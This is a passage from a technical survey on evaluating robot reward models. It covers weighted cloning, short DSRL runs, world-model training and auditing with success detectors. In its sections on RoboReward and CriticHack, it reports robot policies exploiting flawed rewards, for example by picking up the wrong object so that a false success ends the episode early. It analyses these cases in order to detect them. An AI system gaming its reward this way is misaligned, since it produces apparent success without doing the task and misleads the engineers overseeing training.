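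Filtering with Qwen3-VL lowered the success rate by 11.6 points on the can task and 28.4 points on the drawer task, but raised it on the other two. The 95% interval for the loss (Newcombe's method) is −6 to 28 points on the can task, so that loss may be due to chance, and 12 to 43 points on the drawer task. Cloning a random selection of the policy's own drawer attempts should have left its success rate near 47%. Qwen3-VL therefore probably selected failed attempts at a higher rate than successful ones, unless cutting rollouts short caused the drop.

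The tissue task shows why the controls matter. A policy that succeeds in 8.3% of attempts would produce about five successes in 60 rollouts, yet both clones ended up succeeding about 90% of the time. A handful of good examples may have been enough, or further training on almost any of the rollouts may have helped. Wu and colleagues compare the clones only with the starting policy, so we can't tell which explanation is right from their results.

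Chen and colleagues used a stronger comparison for folding T-shirts. They had 200 hours of demonstrations of varying quality and trained four policies from the same pretrained model: one on all the data, one on the 20 hours of demonstrations that took less than two minutes, and two on all the data with reward-aligned weights. One of these two used weights from SARM, and the other used weights from ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns about failure from videos played partly backwards. Each policy had 12 trials per task.

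| Training data | Fold a flat shirt | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All, unweighted | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, with ReWiND weights | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, with SARM weights | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

On the flat shirt, ReWiND did no better than a simple rule based on elapsed time. Such a rule is worth adding to the controls, because a reward model that can't beat it doesn't justify the computation it requires. SARM led on both tasks, although the 95% interval for its advantage over ReWiND is wide, from −4 to 61 points on the flat shirt and from 2 to 67 on the crumpled one.

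SARM was also more accurate on recordings, correctly sorting 35 of 36 robot rollouts into successes, partial successes and failures, while ReWiND correctly sorted 27. But the cloning test used human demonstrations, so the weights mainly had to separate efficient movements from clumsy ones. A good result on that test is weaker evidence that a reward model can reject a robot's failed attempts.

### Relevant clips can still be bad examples

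Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested selection on 50 recordings of a two-armed robot, without task labels. Each recording contained five tasks in random order, such as stirring a pot and opening a red drawer. They cut the recordings into 615 clips wherever the arm's speed or the gripper's state marked a break. For each task, four methods each picked the 100 clips that best matched the instruction. Robometer and the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model ranked the clips by their VOC. The other methods were SigLIP, which measures how well images match a text, and STRAP, a retrieval method for robot data.

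The baselines often found clips of the right task, but pretrained policies fine-tuned on those clips performed poorly. On the two tasks evaluated, with 20 trials per policy, policies trained on Robometer's selections succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best baseline's. The baselines had selected more clips in which the robot attempted the right task badly. Policies trained on SigLIP's selections, for example, often reached for the drawer without opening it.

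A small check with known outcomes suggests the same cause. Each method chose five clips from a collection that included seven attempts to open the drawer: three successes, two partial successes and two failures. Robometer chose all the successes and partial successes. RoboReward chose two successes, one partial success and both failures. On a second task, unzipping a pencil case, RoboReward chose two failures and three clips of other tasks. Counting relevant clips would therefore have been misleading, since a failed attempt to open the drawer is as relevant as a successful one.

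### How much can better weights achieve?

Li and colleagues also trained policies, with a method that gives a rough idea of how well weighted cloning can work when the outcomes are known. They replaced the reward model with a graph of recorded moments, built separately for each task:

1. Every half second of each recording becomes a node, linked to the next moment in the same recording.
2. Links between recordings join moments that look alike from all three cameras and have the gripper in the same state.
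3. A shortest-path search finds the smallest number of remaining steps from each node to a successful ending.
4. A one-second stretch of movement has a weight between 1 and 1.5 if it shortens the remaining path without a large setback on the way, and 0 otherwise.

The method can thus keep the good moments of a failed attempt and drop the clumsy ones from a success. It needs people to label how each attempt ended. It separated all the successes from the failures in the test above, but the graph already contained those attempts and their outcomes. In a stricter test on tightening screws, with a graph built from 100 successful demonstrations, it missed 2 of 18 new successes and accepted none of 17 new failures. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate still reaches 18%, and a rate that high would mean a purity of 67% at p = 0.3.

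Policies trained with the graph's weights over several rounds of data collection reached 91% success. On all four tasks they outperformed unweighted cloning, cloning weighted by learned action values, and SARM-style weighting. This suggests that a disappointing result with a learned reward may reflect poor weights rather than a limit of weighted cloning. The results can't be used to rank the four reward models from the purity table, because only the SARM-style reward was used to train a policy.

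### Do cloning and reinforcement learning prefer the same rewards?

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question within one paper. Its reward model, also called Grana, takes a list of subtasks, picks the first unfinished one and estimates how much of it the robot has done. If the robot has finished six of the nine subtasks in assembling a toy airplane and half of the seventh, progress is 6.5/9. Dropping a screw resets the seventh subtask but not the first six.

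Weighted cloning gave each action a weight of 1, 0.5 or 0 by comparing progress between adjacent video frames, using the same thresholds for every reward model. A policy that had learned from 20 demonstrations and succeeded in 25% of attempts first collected 12 new trajectories, with people correcting it. All conditions then trained on the combined 32 recordings. For offline RL, different reward models scored the same set of rollouts on two other tasks.

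| | Weighted cloning | Offline RL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Assemble a toy airplane; assemble a toy car | Insert a star; move a tube from a box to a rack |
| Preparation of the reward models | 100 labeled attempts at each task | No labels from either task |
| Recordings per task | 32 | 50; 45 |
| Trials per policy | 12 | 20; 12 |
| Success with Grana | 58%; 58% | 65%; 67% |
| Success with a rival | SARM2: 33%; 42% | Strongest rival: 50%; 42% |
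| Success without weights | 42%; 42% | – |

Grana came first in both tests, but the tests differ in their tasks and in how the researchers prepared the reward models. The results therefore can't show whether cloning and RL would rank the other models in the same order. Grana's lead in the cloning test is also uncertain. Across the two cloning tasks, its policies succeeded in 14 of 24 trials and SARM2's in 9, which gives a 95% interval for the difference of −7 to 45 percentage points.

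Wu and colleagues add an indirect comparison. They also used their rewards for online RL with PPO in simulation, on tasks the reward model hadn't seen. The starting policy scored 55.6%. Training with LRM raised this to 58.9%, while training with Qwen3-VL's progress scores lowered it to 54.4%. Training with the simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, so there was little room to improve. These figures average five evaluation seeds of a single trained policy per reward.

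Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used offline RL to train a small real arm on tasks such as putting bread in an oven, for which they had 30 successful and 45 failed attempts. Policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded 2.4 times as often as the best baseline. RoboReward's policies did about as well as policies trained with a reward given only for success.

| Reward models | Cloning | Reinforcement learning | Same winner? |
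|---|---|---|---|
| Grana and rivals | Grana ahead on both tasks | Grana ahead on both other tasks, offline | Yes |
| LRM and Qwen3-VL | LRM ahead on three of four real tasks | LRM ahead in simulation, online | Yes, except on the tissue task |
| Robometer and RoboReward | Robometer ahead on average over two tasks | Robometer ahead on two other tasks, offline | Yes |

The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. Three random guesses would all match the RL results one time in eight, and each winner is the model the paper introduced. Tests on recordings had also favored all three winners, so cloning did not correct a wrong ranking in any of these cases.

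Cloning also tested whether a reward model was useful at all, because success with weighted data could be compared with success with unweighted data. Error on recordings has no equivalent baseline. Among the reward models compared with Grana, SARM2 had the lowest error on recordings, averaged over the two assembly tasks, yet weighting the data with it gave no higher success than leaving the data unweighted.

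### What a fixed dataset can hide

The amount of data can hide differences between rewards. If the recordings include enough good demonstrations, even a policy trained with poor weights may have plenty of them to imitate. If 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed, a loose filter might keep 270 successes and 210 failures, while a strict one keeps 30 successes and no failures. The loose filter could train the better policy because 30 examples are too few.

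More rounds of data collection can also reveal differences that are hard to see after one round. Li and colleagues trained three kinds of policy to insert a graphics card, with and without the graph's weights. After the first round, the weighted versions led by only 6, 2 and 2 percentage points. After the third, they led by 29, 21 and 38.

Even perfect outcome labels may produce no visible gain. In a second round, Cao and colleagues started from policies that had succeeded in 58% of trials and added 12 new rollouts per task, all successful. Unweighted cloning on these and the original demonstrations reached 50% success on the airplane and 42% on the car, while cloning with Grana's weights reached 75% and 67%. The 58% may be an overestimate, since the researchers chose the best-performing policies from the first round. Filtering only by final outcome would have kept all 12 rollouts per task,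 leaving the training data unchanged. The gain from Grana's weights, if it holds up in more than 12 trials, came from identifying the better movements within successful attempts.

As in best-of-N, the engineer should select behavior separately for each starting position. Otherwise, a reward model that gives higher scores to easy starts could leave the clone with few examples of opening a shut drawer.

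Like best-of-N, filtered cloning can't test the reward model on behavior that nobody recorded, such as blocking the camera. The cloned policy may reach new situations, but the reward model doesn't affect what happens there, because the policy isn't trained on scores from those situations. Most of the RL results above share this limitation because they come from offline RL.

A reward model's accuracy can change when the policy changes. Wu and colleagues kept their progress model fixed and tested it on rollouts from before and after RL. Its accuracy at ranking pairs rose from 80.1% to 93.4%, perhaps because the trained policy produced clearer successes. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward could have lowered accuracy instead, and tests on the pre-RL rollouts alone would not have revealed the drop.

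## Can a short fine-tuning run stand in for a full one?

Even a short RL run lets the reward shape new behavior, which cloning from a fixed dataset does not. The policy changes, the reward model scores the resulting attempts, and those scores change the policy again. In one real-robot study that tested policies at several checkpoints, the reward that eventually performed best already ranked first after 30 training attempts on three of four tasks. On the hardest task, hardly any policy had improved by then, and the two leading rewards were tied.

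An engineer can shorten a run by stopping after fewer steps, using fewer tasks, training only a small part of the policy, or replacing the robot with a simulator or a learned model of the world. Stopping early favors rewards that the policy learns from quickly, and a small set of tasks may happen to suit one reward. A policy with few trainable parts can't learn all the behavior that a flawed reward might encourage, and a simulated robot may behave differently from a real one.

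### How DSRL made real-robot runs affordable

DSRL leaves a pretrained policy π frozen and learns only which noise to feed it. The pretrained policy can be set up so that the same camera image s and noise vector w always produce the same action, a = π(s, w). Ordinarily the robot draws w from a normal distribution, but in DSRL a much smaller policy chooses w based on the image. The RL algorithm treats w as the action and the frozen policy as part of the environment.

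This saves robot time because the frozen policy already produces sensible movements, so the algorithm only has to learn which to prefer. It also avoids computing gradients through the large policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues used DSRL on π₀, a policy with 3.3 billion parameters that outputs 1,600 numbers at a time. After 65 episodes on a real arm, the robot put a spoon on a plate in 19 of 20 trials, up from 15. In simulation, DSRL needed at least five to ten times fewer samples than rival methods for training diffusion policies. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which fine-tunes robot policies that respond with a delay, also found that DSRL improved much faster than residual RL, in which a second network adds corrections to the policy's movements.

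Different noise vectors often produce nearly the same movement, and one version of DSRL uses this to learn from less data. It learns the value of each movement, Q(s, a), and then trains a second estimate for noise vectors to match Q(s, π(s, w)), so it learns about many noise vectors from one attempt. This halved the number of samples needed on the simulated nut-and-peg task, but the real-arm runs used the simpler version.

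DSRL still takes some tuning. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) notes that DSRL trains an actor and 2 to 10 critics, the networks that estimate future reward, and proposes searching for one fixed noise vector instead. This search could be an even shorter test. The engineer would record a few rollouts with each of several noise vectors, then select the vector whose rollouts score highest under each reward model. This is best-of-N applied to policies, and the same rollouts could test every candidate reward.

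Freezing the policy also hides some reward errors. Suppose the reward model gives the maximum reward when the robot blocks the camera. A DSRL run can't reveal this error if no noise vector makes the frozen policy block the camera. RL that updates all the policy's weights might find that behavior.

### Forty minutes with Robometer and RoboReward

In the DSRL runs described earlier, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues started from a policy with a 20% success rate. On the bowl task, RL raised it to 85% with Robometer and 55% with the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model. On the two-stage task with the corn and the lid, the success rates were 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Each run used a Franka arm at a cluttered table and lasted 10,000 steps, or at most 45 minutes. With 20 trials per policy, the 95% interval for Robometer's lead is 2 to 53 percentage points on the bowl task and 19 to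 70 on the two-stage task.

The researchers traced the gap to false positives. RoboReward often gave 5 out of 5 when the robot picked up the wrong object. During training on the bowl task, it produced 6 true positives and 45 false positives, while Robometer produced 18 true positives and no false positives.

These errors were especially harmful because the reward model also ended the episodes. The reward for each step before the end was the predicted progress minus 1, so a long attempt accumulated a large penalty. Attempts could last up to 240 steps, so picking up the wrong object and ending the episode at step 50 avoided up to 190 more steps of penalty.

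On the two-stage task, the starting policy tended to drop the corn near the pot. RoboReward often scored this 5 out of 5, which moved the robot on to the lid stage and reduced the basic penalty from 2 to 1 per step. After training, the policy often dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

An engineer could have noticed this problem well before the 10,000th step by watching the first five accepted attempts. If 45 of every 51 accepted attempts are false, usually four or five of the first five will be false. Watching them takes a few minutes and requires no separate evaluation trials.

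The result applies to one way of using RoboReward. Its developers trained it to score whole episodes, and in their own robot study a larger version brought the drawer policy to 80%. Here it also scored unfinished attempts. Having a person end the episodes would have separated the effects of bad rewards from the effects of bad stopping decisions.

The runs also stopped at a fixed budget, so even this comparison doesn't show how full training would have ended. RoboReward's policy might have kept improving after reaching 55%, or become worse.

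### When learning curves cross

Early results predict final ones only if the learning curves keep their order. The invented example below shows how they can fail to. Reward A gives full marks once the drawer is nearly open, while reward B does so only when it is fully open. A is easier to earn, so its policy improves quickly, but the robot learns to stop pulling too soon. Both policies start at 10% success and follow

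success after t episodes = L − (L − 10%)·e^(−t/T)

where L is the final level and T sets the speed. For A, L is 50% and T is 20 episodes. For B, L is 90% and T is 100 episodes.

| Training episodes | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35% | 25% |
| 40 | 45% | 36% |
| 66 | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | 50% | 61% |
| 300 | 50% | 86% |

Anyone who stopped before about 65 episodes would choose A and eventually lose 40 percentage points.

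B's policy improves faster than A's from episode 23 on, long before it overtakes A's in performance. But 20 trials at each checkpoint are far too few to detect this by comparing recent gains. Between episodes 20 and 40, A gains 9 points and B gains 12, a difference of 3, while the standard error of each gain is about 15 points.

Learning curves can also meet without crossing. On tasks that RL eventually solves even with a plain success signal, like the two simulated closing tasks of Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, an early checkpoint may show a large performance gap that disappears by the end of training. The reward that trains faster still saves robot time, but it doesn't necessarily produce a better policy.

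### Early and late checkpoints on four real tasks

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates after 30, 60 and 90 training rollouts, which lets readers check for crossings on a real robot. Its reward model, also called RARM, needs one successful demonstration of the task. The model cuts the demonstration into short clips and finds the one that best matches the robot's latest movement. That clip's position in the demonstration is the progress estimate. RARM gives a reward of 1 only if the estimate exceeds its previous maximum and the match is good enough. Each clip's threshold for a good enough match is 0.5 below the highest matching score the clip receives within the demonstration.

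The researchers compared RARM with Robometer and a binary success reward. They used DSRL with π₀ on a two-armed robot and tested each checkpoint in 30 trials. The last three columns show successes after 30, 60 and 90 training rollouts.

| Task | Starting policy | Binary reward | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 16, 19, 23 | 17, 18, 20 | 19, 23, 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 9, 15, 20 | 13, 17, 20 | 17, 21, 25 |
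| Pass a container between hands | 2 | 5, 12, 14 | 3, 4, 5 | 14, 22, 23 |
| Fold a shirt | 2 | 2, 3, 7 | 4, 9, 9 | 4, 12, 25 |

RARM finished first on all four tasks and already led on three of them after 30 rollouts. Comparing three rewards on four tasks gives 12 pairs, nine of which kept their order between the first checkpoint and the last. Of the other three, one reversed, one began as a tie, and one ended as a tie. No pair reversed between the second checkpoint and the last.

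The ranking reversed on only one task, the drawer, where Robometer first led the binary reward by 17 to 16 but ended behind it by 20 to 23. Chance could easily explain this, since the 95% interval for the final difference runs from −13 to 31 points. But the ranking also reversed when all four tasks were pooled, with Robometer ahead by 31% to 27% after 30 rollouts and behind by 45% to 53% after 90. The container-passing task, where Robometer's policy barely improved, contributed most to this change. Testing only the eraser task would not have revealed this weakness.

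The shirt-folding task shows a more serious limitation of short runs. After 30 rollouts, RARM and Robometer were tied at 4 successes, only 2 more than the starting policy. By 90 rollouts, RARM led 25 to 9, a gap of 53 percentage points with an interval from 29 to 70. An engineer who broke the tie at random after 30 rollouts would have had an even chance of picking the much worse reward.

Comparing recordings gave a clearer signal on this task. Yang and colleagues counted how often each model's progress estimate reached a new high in one successful and one failed folding attempt. The failure collected half as much reward as the success with RARM, and 88% as much with Robometer. One pair of attempts is weak evidence, but it suggests that recordings are also worth checking when a short run produces no clear improvement.

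A short run may show no improvement even when the reward is perfect. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained policies in the LIBERO simulator with its true success signal. On a group of ten long tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 20.2% of episodes. Success was 17.6% after about 500 training episodes and only 22.4% after about 2,500. On ten tasks with unfamiliar objects, success rose from 46.4% to 60.2% and then 78.8% after the same numbers of training episodes. This is another reason to include a run with the best reward available. If that reward produces no improvement either, the run is too short to judge the others.

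None of the real-robot results establish how full training would rank the rewards. The shirt policy trained with RARM had gained 13 successes over the last 30 rollouts, so it was probably still improving when the experiment ended. The winning model was also the researchers' own, and its large early leads make these tasks less informative about how to rank closely matched rewards.

### Dropping weak rewards early

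If early rankings are reasonably reliable, an engineer can stop training with the weakest rewards and spend the robot time on the others. Successive halving, a standard method for choosing training settings, does this in rounds. It trains every candidate briefly, drops the worse half, trains the rest for twice as long as in the previous round, and repeats until one remains.

With eight rewards, the first round of halving might use 20 episodes per reward. Four rewards would then get 40 more episodes each, and two of those another 80 each. Each round uses 160 episodes, for a total of 480. Training with all eight rewards for 140 episodes each would use 1,120, so halving uses 57% fewer episodes.

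Evaluation reduces that saving. Running 20 trials for each remaining reward in each of the three rounds adds 280 episodes, while evaluating all eight once at the end adds 160. With evaluation included, the totals are 760 and 1,280 episodes, a saving of 41%.

In the data from Yang and colleagues, a similar schedule would have found the best reward, but without reducing the total number of training rollouts and evaluation trials. Dropping the worst reward after 30 rollouts and the next worst after 60 would have kept RARM on every task and cut training from 270 rollouts per task to 180. But running 30 trials at every checkpoint would have raised evaluation from 90 trials per task to 180, so the total would have been 360 either way.

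Estimating the success rate roughly from recent training rollouts would avoid much of this work, since an operator in the experiment already recorded whether each rollout succeeded. The estimates may be somewhat low because the policy is still exploring, but this applies to every reward in the comparison.

Successive halving finds the best reward only if it stays in the upper half at every cut. In the crossing example, reward B might be dropped at the first cut, at 20 episodes, when it is 10 points behind. If it lasted until the final cut, at 140 episodes, it would beat A by 70% to 50%. A longer first round makes this mistake less likely but saves less training.

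*ORSO* (2024) generates a set of candidate reward functions and keeps a separate policy for each. In each round, the algorithm uses a selection rule to pick one candidate, trains that candidate's policy further with RL, and evaluates the policy on the true task reward. It then updates the candidate's estimated performance, selection count, and confidence interval.

One common selection rule of this kind picks the candidate with the highest value of

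average result + c·√(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the rule has chosen that candidate, and c controls how strongly it favors candidates it has rarely tried. The second term grows while a candidate waits, so a slow starter can get another chance. The assumption that early ranks persist is weaker here than in successive halving, but it doesn't disappear. The average includes the poor results from the start of training, which can keep a slowly improving policy at a disadvantage for a long time.

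Both methods have to compare policies by true success rather than by the candidate rewards' own scores, because a reward that scores everything highly would always win. A simulator can supply the true outcomes automatically, but on a real robot a person has to watch the attempts.

### Training in a learned world model

A world model predicts the camera images that will follow from an action, so a policy can be trained without a robot. The policy outputs an action, the world model generates the resulting video, and the reward model scores it. This saves robot time but adds a second source of error. If the generated video shows a drawer opening when a real one would have stayed shut, even a perfect reward model will reward the wrong action.

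In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained policies in seven world models with three learned rewards on two tasks from the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator, for a total of 42 runs. They then tested the policies in the simulator. One reward was a small network trained on 3,000 simulator trajectories. Another was Qwen3.5-9B, a VLM, without further training. The third measured how closely the predicted image resembled an image of the completed task. The table averages the results over the seven world models.

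| Training | Press a bell | Adjust a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| World models, trained network as reward | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| World models, Qwen3.5-9B as reward | 57.6% | 60.3% |
| World models, image similarity as reward | 60.7% | 60.9% |
| Simulator, with its own reward | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Jin and colleagues report that success rates under different rewards had Spearman correlations between 0.71 and 0.96 across the seven world models and two tasks. World models that worked well with one reward therefore tended to work well with another, which is useful for choosing a world model. To choose a reward, though, an engineer needs to know whether the reward that trains the best policy in a world model also does so in full training.

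The reward results were somewhat consistent across world models, with the trained network producing the best policy in 11 of the 14 combinations of world model and task. But the world models could share the same errors, especially since the researchers used the same 3,000 trajectories to adapt them and to train the winning reward. Each combination had only one training seed. The researchers also reported the best checkpoint of each run, so a reward that damaged the policy later in training would not have ranked lower for it.

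Wang, Yu and colleagues tested whether a world model can be useful on tasks it wasn't trained on. They trained one on attempts at 90 LIBERO tasks, then used it to train policies for 40 others. A second version was also trained on one demonstration of each new task. The table gives average success in the true simulator.

| Reward | World model without the new tasks | World model with one demonstration per task |
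|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 43.4% | 43.4% |
| Classifier trained on one demonstration per task | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-VL, without further training | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| Robometer | 50.6% | 53.2% |

The classifier was a bad reward in both world models, where training with it left the policy worse than before. The other two rewards ranked differently in the two world models, but each average comes from 2,000 test episodes and has a standard error of about 1 point, so these rewards may be equally good overall. They differed more on particular kinds of tasks. Qwen3-VL led by about 9 points on the long tasks in both world models. Robometer led on the tasks with unfamiliar objects, by 4 points in one world model and 8 in the other, perhaps because its training data had included these tasks.

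The quality of the world model can matter more than the choice between good rewards. On the tasks with unfamiliar objects, training in the first world model with Qwen3-VL as the reward raised success by only 0.8 points. After the researchers trained the world model on 500 rollouts from those tasks, the same reward raised success by 33.4 points. An engineer who tried only the first version could easily have blamed the reward for the small gain.

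Those two runs included a check for false successes produced by the world model. Whenever Qwen3-VL accepted an attempt, the world model generated a second video of the same actions with different random noise. If Qwen3-VL rejected the second video, the algorithm discarded the attempt. Across all 40 tasks, this check raised average success by about 3 points in both world models from the table. An engineer could also use disagreement between the two videos as a sign that a reward comparison depends on unreliable predictions.

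Training in a world model can improve real robots too. Wang, Yu and colleagues raised a real arm's average success on four tasks from 50.0% to 71.7%, with 30 trials per task. They used only one reward, so the result doesn't show whether the world model would rank several rewards correctly.

Neither study trained policies with its learned rewards in the true simulator, which would have provided the missing comparison. Jin and colleagues could have taken a first look with six more runs, one for each learned reward on each task.

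## What can checking rollouts with a success detector catch?

RoboReward's false positives on the bowl task were visible in the videos well before training ended. An engineer can look for such errors systematically by auditing rollouts from the current policy, or from one that has trained only briefly. The audit compares the reward model's outputs with those of an independent success detector and with human labels on a sample. This can show which kinds of failure the reward model rewards and how often, but only among failures that the policy already produces.

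### The procedure

Suppose a drawer policy has trained for a short time and the engineer has recordings of 200 rollouts:

1. The reward model scores all 200, with the same instruction and acceptance threshold as in training.
2. A success detector passes or fails each rollout, ideally with a camera view that the reward model doesn't get.
3. People label a sample of the rollouts without seeing either verdict.
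4. For each failure in the sample, they note what went wrong.
5. The engineer calculates how often the reward model accepted each type of failure, and repeats the audit after the policy has changed.

Labelers need a written definition of success, or they may disagree about whether a nearly open drawer counts. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) used the majority vote when raters disagreed.

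The invented results below show why the type of failure matters.

| What went wrong | Failed rollouts | Reward accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the handle | 90 | 0 | 0% |
| Left the drawer partly open | 50 | 6 | 12% |
| Opened the wrong drawer | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All failures | 160 | 16 | 10% |

Half of the wrong-drawer attempts earn a reward, even though the overall rate of 10% may look tolerable. If training makes those attempts more common, the overall rate will climb toward 50% even if the reward model doesn't change. A rising success rate doesn't rule this out. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment, CriticHack, in which training against a frozen reward raised both true successes and wrong-object failures.

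### Which rollouts should people watch?

In this example, the other 40 rollouts are successes, and the reward model accepts 36 of them. Someone who watches videos at random finds a false positive in 8% of them. Among the 52 rollouts that the reward model accepts, which are also the ones RL would reinforce, 31% are false positives.

The detector can narrow the search further. Suppose its sensitivity, the share of successes it accepts, is 0.9, and its specificity, the share of failures it rejects, is 0.8. If its errors are unrelated to the reward model's, it will reject about 13 of the 16 false positives and 4 of the 36 true successes. About three quarters of those 17 videos are false positives, so it makes sense to watch them first. The other three false positives are among the rollouts that both models accept, so people need to watch some of those too.

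Checking only high-scoring rollouts can't reveal successes that the reward model missed. The engineer could therefore have people watch all 52 accepted rollouts and a random quarter of the 148 rejected ones, 89 videos in total. If one of the 37 rejected rollouts is a success, it represents four in the full set. With 36 successes and 16 failures among the accepted rollouts, the estimated sensitivity is then 36/40, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 16/160, or 10%. The sensitivity estimate is fragile because it depends on a single video. Finding two missed successes would lower it to 82%, and finding none would raise it to 100%.

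Even a clean result leaves room for error. If people label 60 failed rollouts and the reward model accepted none of them, the 95% upper limit f on its false-positive rate satisfies

(1 − f)^60 = 0.05

which gives f = 4.9%. That could still be too high for a weak policy. If a policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and the reward model recognizes 90% of its successes, a false-positive rate of 4.9% would make about half of all rewards false. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 failed rollouts without a false positive. The limit is also much looser for individual failure types. If only six of the 60 failures were wrong-drawer attempts, the reward model could still accept up to 39% of such attempts.

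### Why the auditor has to be independent

A detector that shares the reward model's weights or training labels will tend to accept the same failures. If it accepted 13 of the 16 false positives above, it would flag only three, and the close agreement between the two models would make the reward model look more accurate than it is.

A reward model can inherit errors from the model that labeled its training data, even if the two have different weights. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on labels from GPT-5 mini. The new model scored 77.96% on the paper's benchmark, close to GPT-5 mini's 78.09%. GPT-5 mini would be a poor check on this model, because any mistake in its labels could appear in both models' verdicts.

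Robometer wouldn't be a fully independent check on the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model either, because both started from the same 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and their training data overlap. Their outputs still differed sharply on the bowl task, so the two models don't make all the same errors.

Conversely, models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured the overlap between each pair's errors by dividing the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The overlap was 0.27 for the two strongest detectors, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, while unrelated errors would have given about 0.14. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity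 and specificity, where guessing scores 0.5) of 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone. With unrelated errors, the vote would have reached about 0.83.

### Correcting a success rate for detector errors

Once the human labels provide an estimate of the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the engineer can use its verdicts to estimate the policy's true success rate. The detector accepts most successes and some failures, so

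observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8 and the detector accepts 48% of rollouts, the true success rate is (0.48 − 0.2)/0.7 = 40%.

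The correction fails if specificity changes with the policy. Suppose the detector rejects 90% of ordinary misses but only 40% of wrong-drawer attempts. Its specificity is 0.8 when a fifth of the failures are wrong-drawer attempts, and 0.6 when three fifths are. If true success stays at 40% while the failures shift this way, the detector will accept 60% of rollouts. An engineer who still used the old specificity would calculate a true success rate of 57% and conclude that the policy had improved by 17 points. Finding the mistake would require human labels on the new failures.

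Dividing by 0.7 also magnifies sampling noise. In the first example, 100 detector verdicts are about as informative as 47 human labels, even if the engineer knows the detector's error rates exactly. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.77, 100 verdicts would be only about as informative as 28 labels.

Overall accuracy isn't enough for the correction because it depends on the mix of successes and failures. RoboFAC-7B, a specialized detector, had a published accuracy of 80.6% on a test set in which about 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, Navasardyan and colleagues found that it rejected all 30 failures but also 28 of the 30 successes. Applying those rates to the original mix gives an accuracy of 81.1%, so a detector that almost always outputs "failure" could have reached the published accuracy.

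The formula corrects only an average. It can't identify which accepted rollouts were failures, so it can't correct the rewards that a policy learns from.

### How good are the detectors?

Du and colleagues were among the first to fine-tune a VLM as a success detector. They trained Flamingo, a 3-billion-parameter model, to answer questions such as whether a robot had inserted a gear. For the robot tasks, an episode counted as a success only if its first clip showed the task unfinished and its last clip showed it finished, so a drawer that was open from the start wouldn't count. The fine-tuned model outperformed detectors built specially for each setting when the instructions were new or the camera angle or surrounding objects changed, but everyday videos of people were harder to judge.

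Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested whether reward models could detect failures in 100 recordings of a Franka arm attempting seven tasks in unfamiliar scenes. The arm succeeded in 30 recordings and failed in 70. Robometer reached an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the 4-billion-parameter RoboReward model and 0.33 for GPT-5 mini. RoboReward scored slightly higher than Robometer on stirring a pot (0.95 against 0.90) but clearly lower on folding a towel (0.40 against 0.58).

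An F1 score doesn't show which errors a detector makes. With success as the positive class, a detector that accepted all the successes and 14 of the failures in these 100 recordings could score 0.81, while one that rejected all the failures but missed ten successes could score 0.80. Those two detectors could have very different effects as rewards, as explained below.

*FailBench* covers many more robots and tasks. The best detector, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 0.77, but scores varied widely between sources, as these five examples show.

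| Recordings | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | RoboReward 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grasping and positioning errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| A policy moving items between bins | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Policies on a shared type of robot at several laboratories | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Low-cost arms stacking, inserting and folding | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Assembly on a task board | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

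Detectors did well when a failure was obvious from which object had moved. Their accuracy was close to chance on assembly, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated, a detail that may occupy a few dozen pixels. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4o, so current models may do better, but an engineer still needs to measure a detector's accuracy on the specific task.

On average, all five specialized detectors scored below the general models they were fine-tuned from, two of them by only 0.003 or less. RoboReward 8B scored 0.62, compared with 0.68 for its base model. For an audit, a general VLM from a different family may therefore be more accurate and more independent than another robot reward model.

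Cropping the video improves accuracy with little extra computation. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash look at four frames and draw a box around the region that would show whether the attempt had succeeded. The same model then judged the cropped video. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

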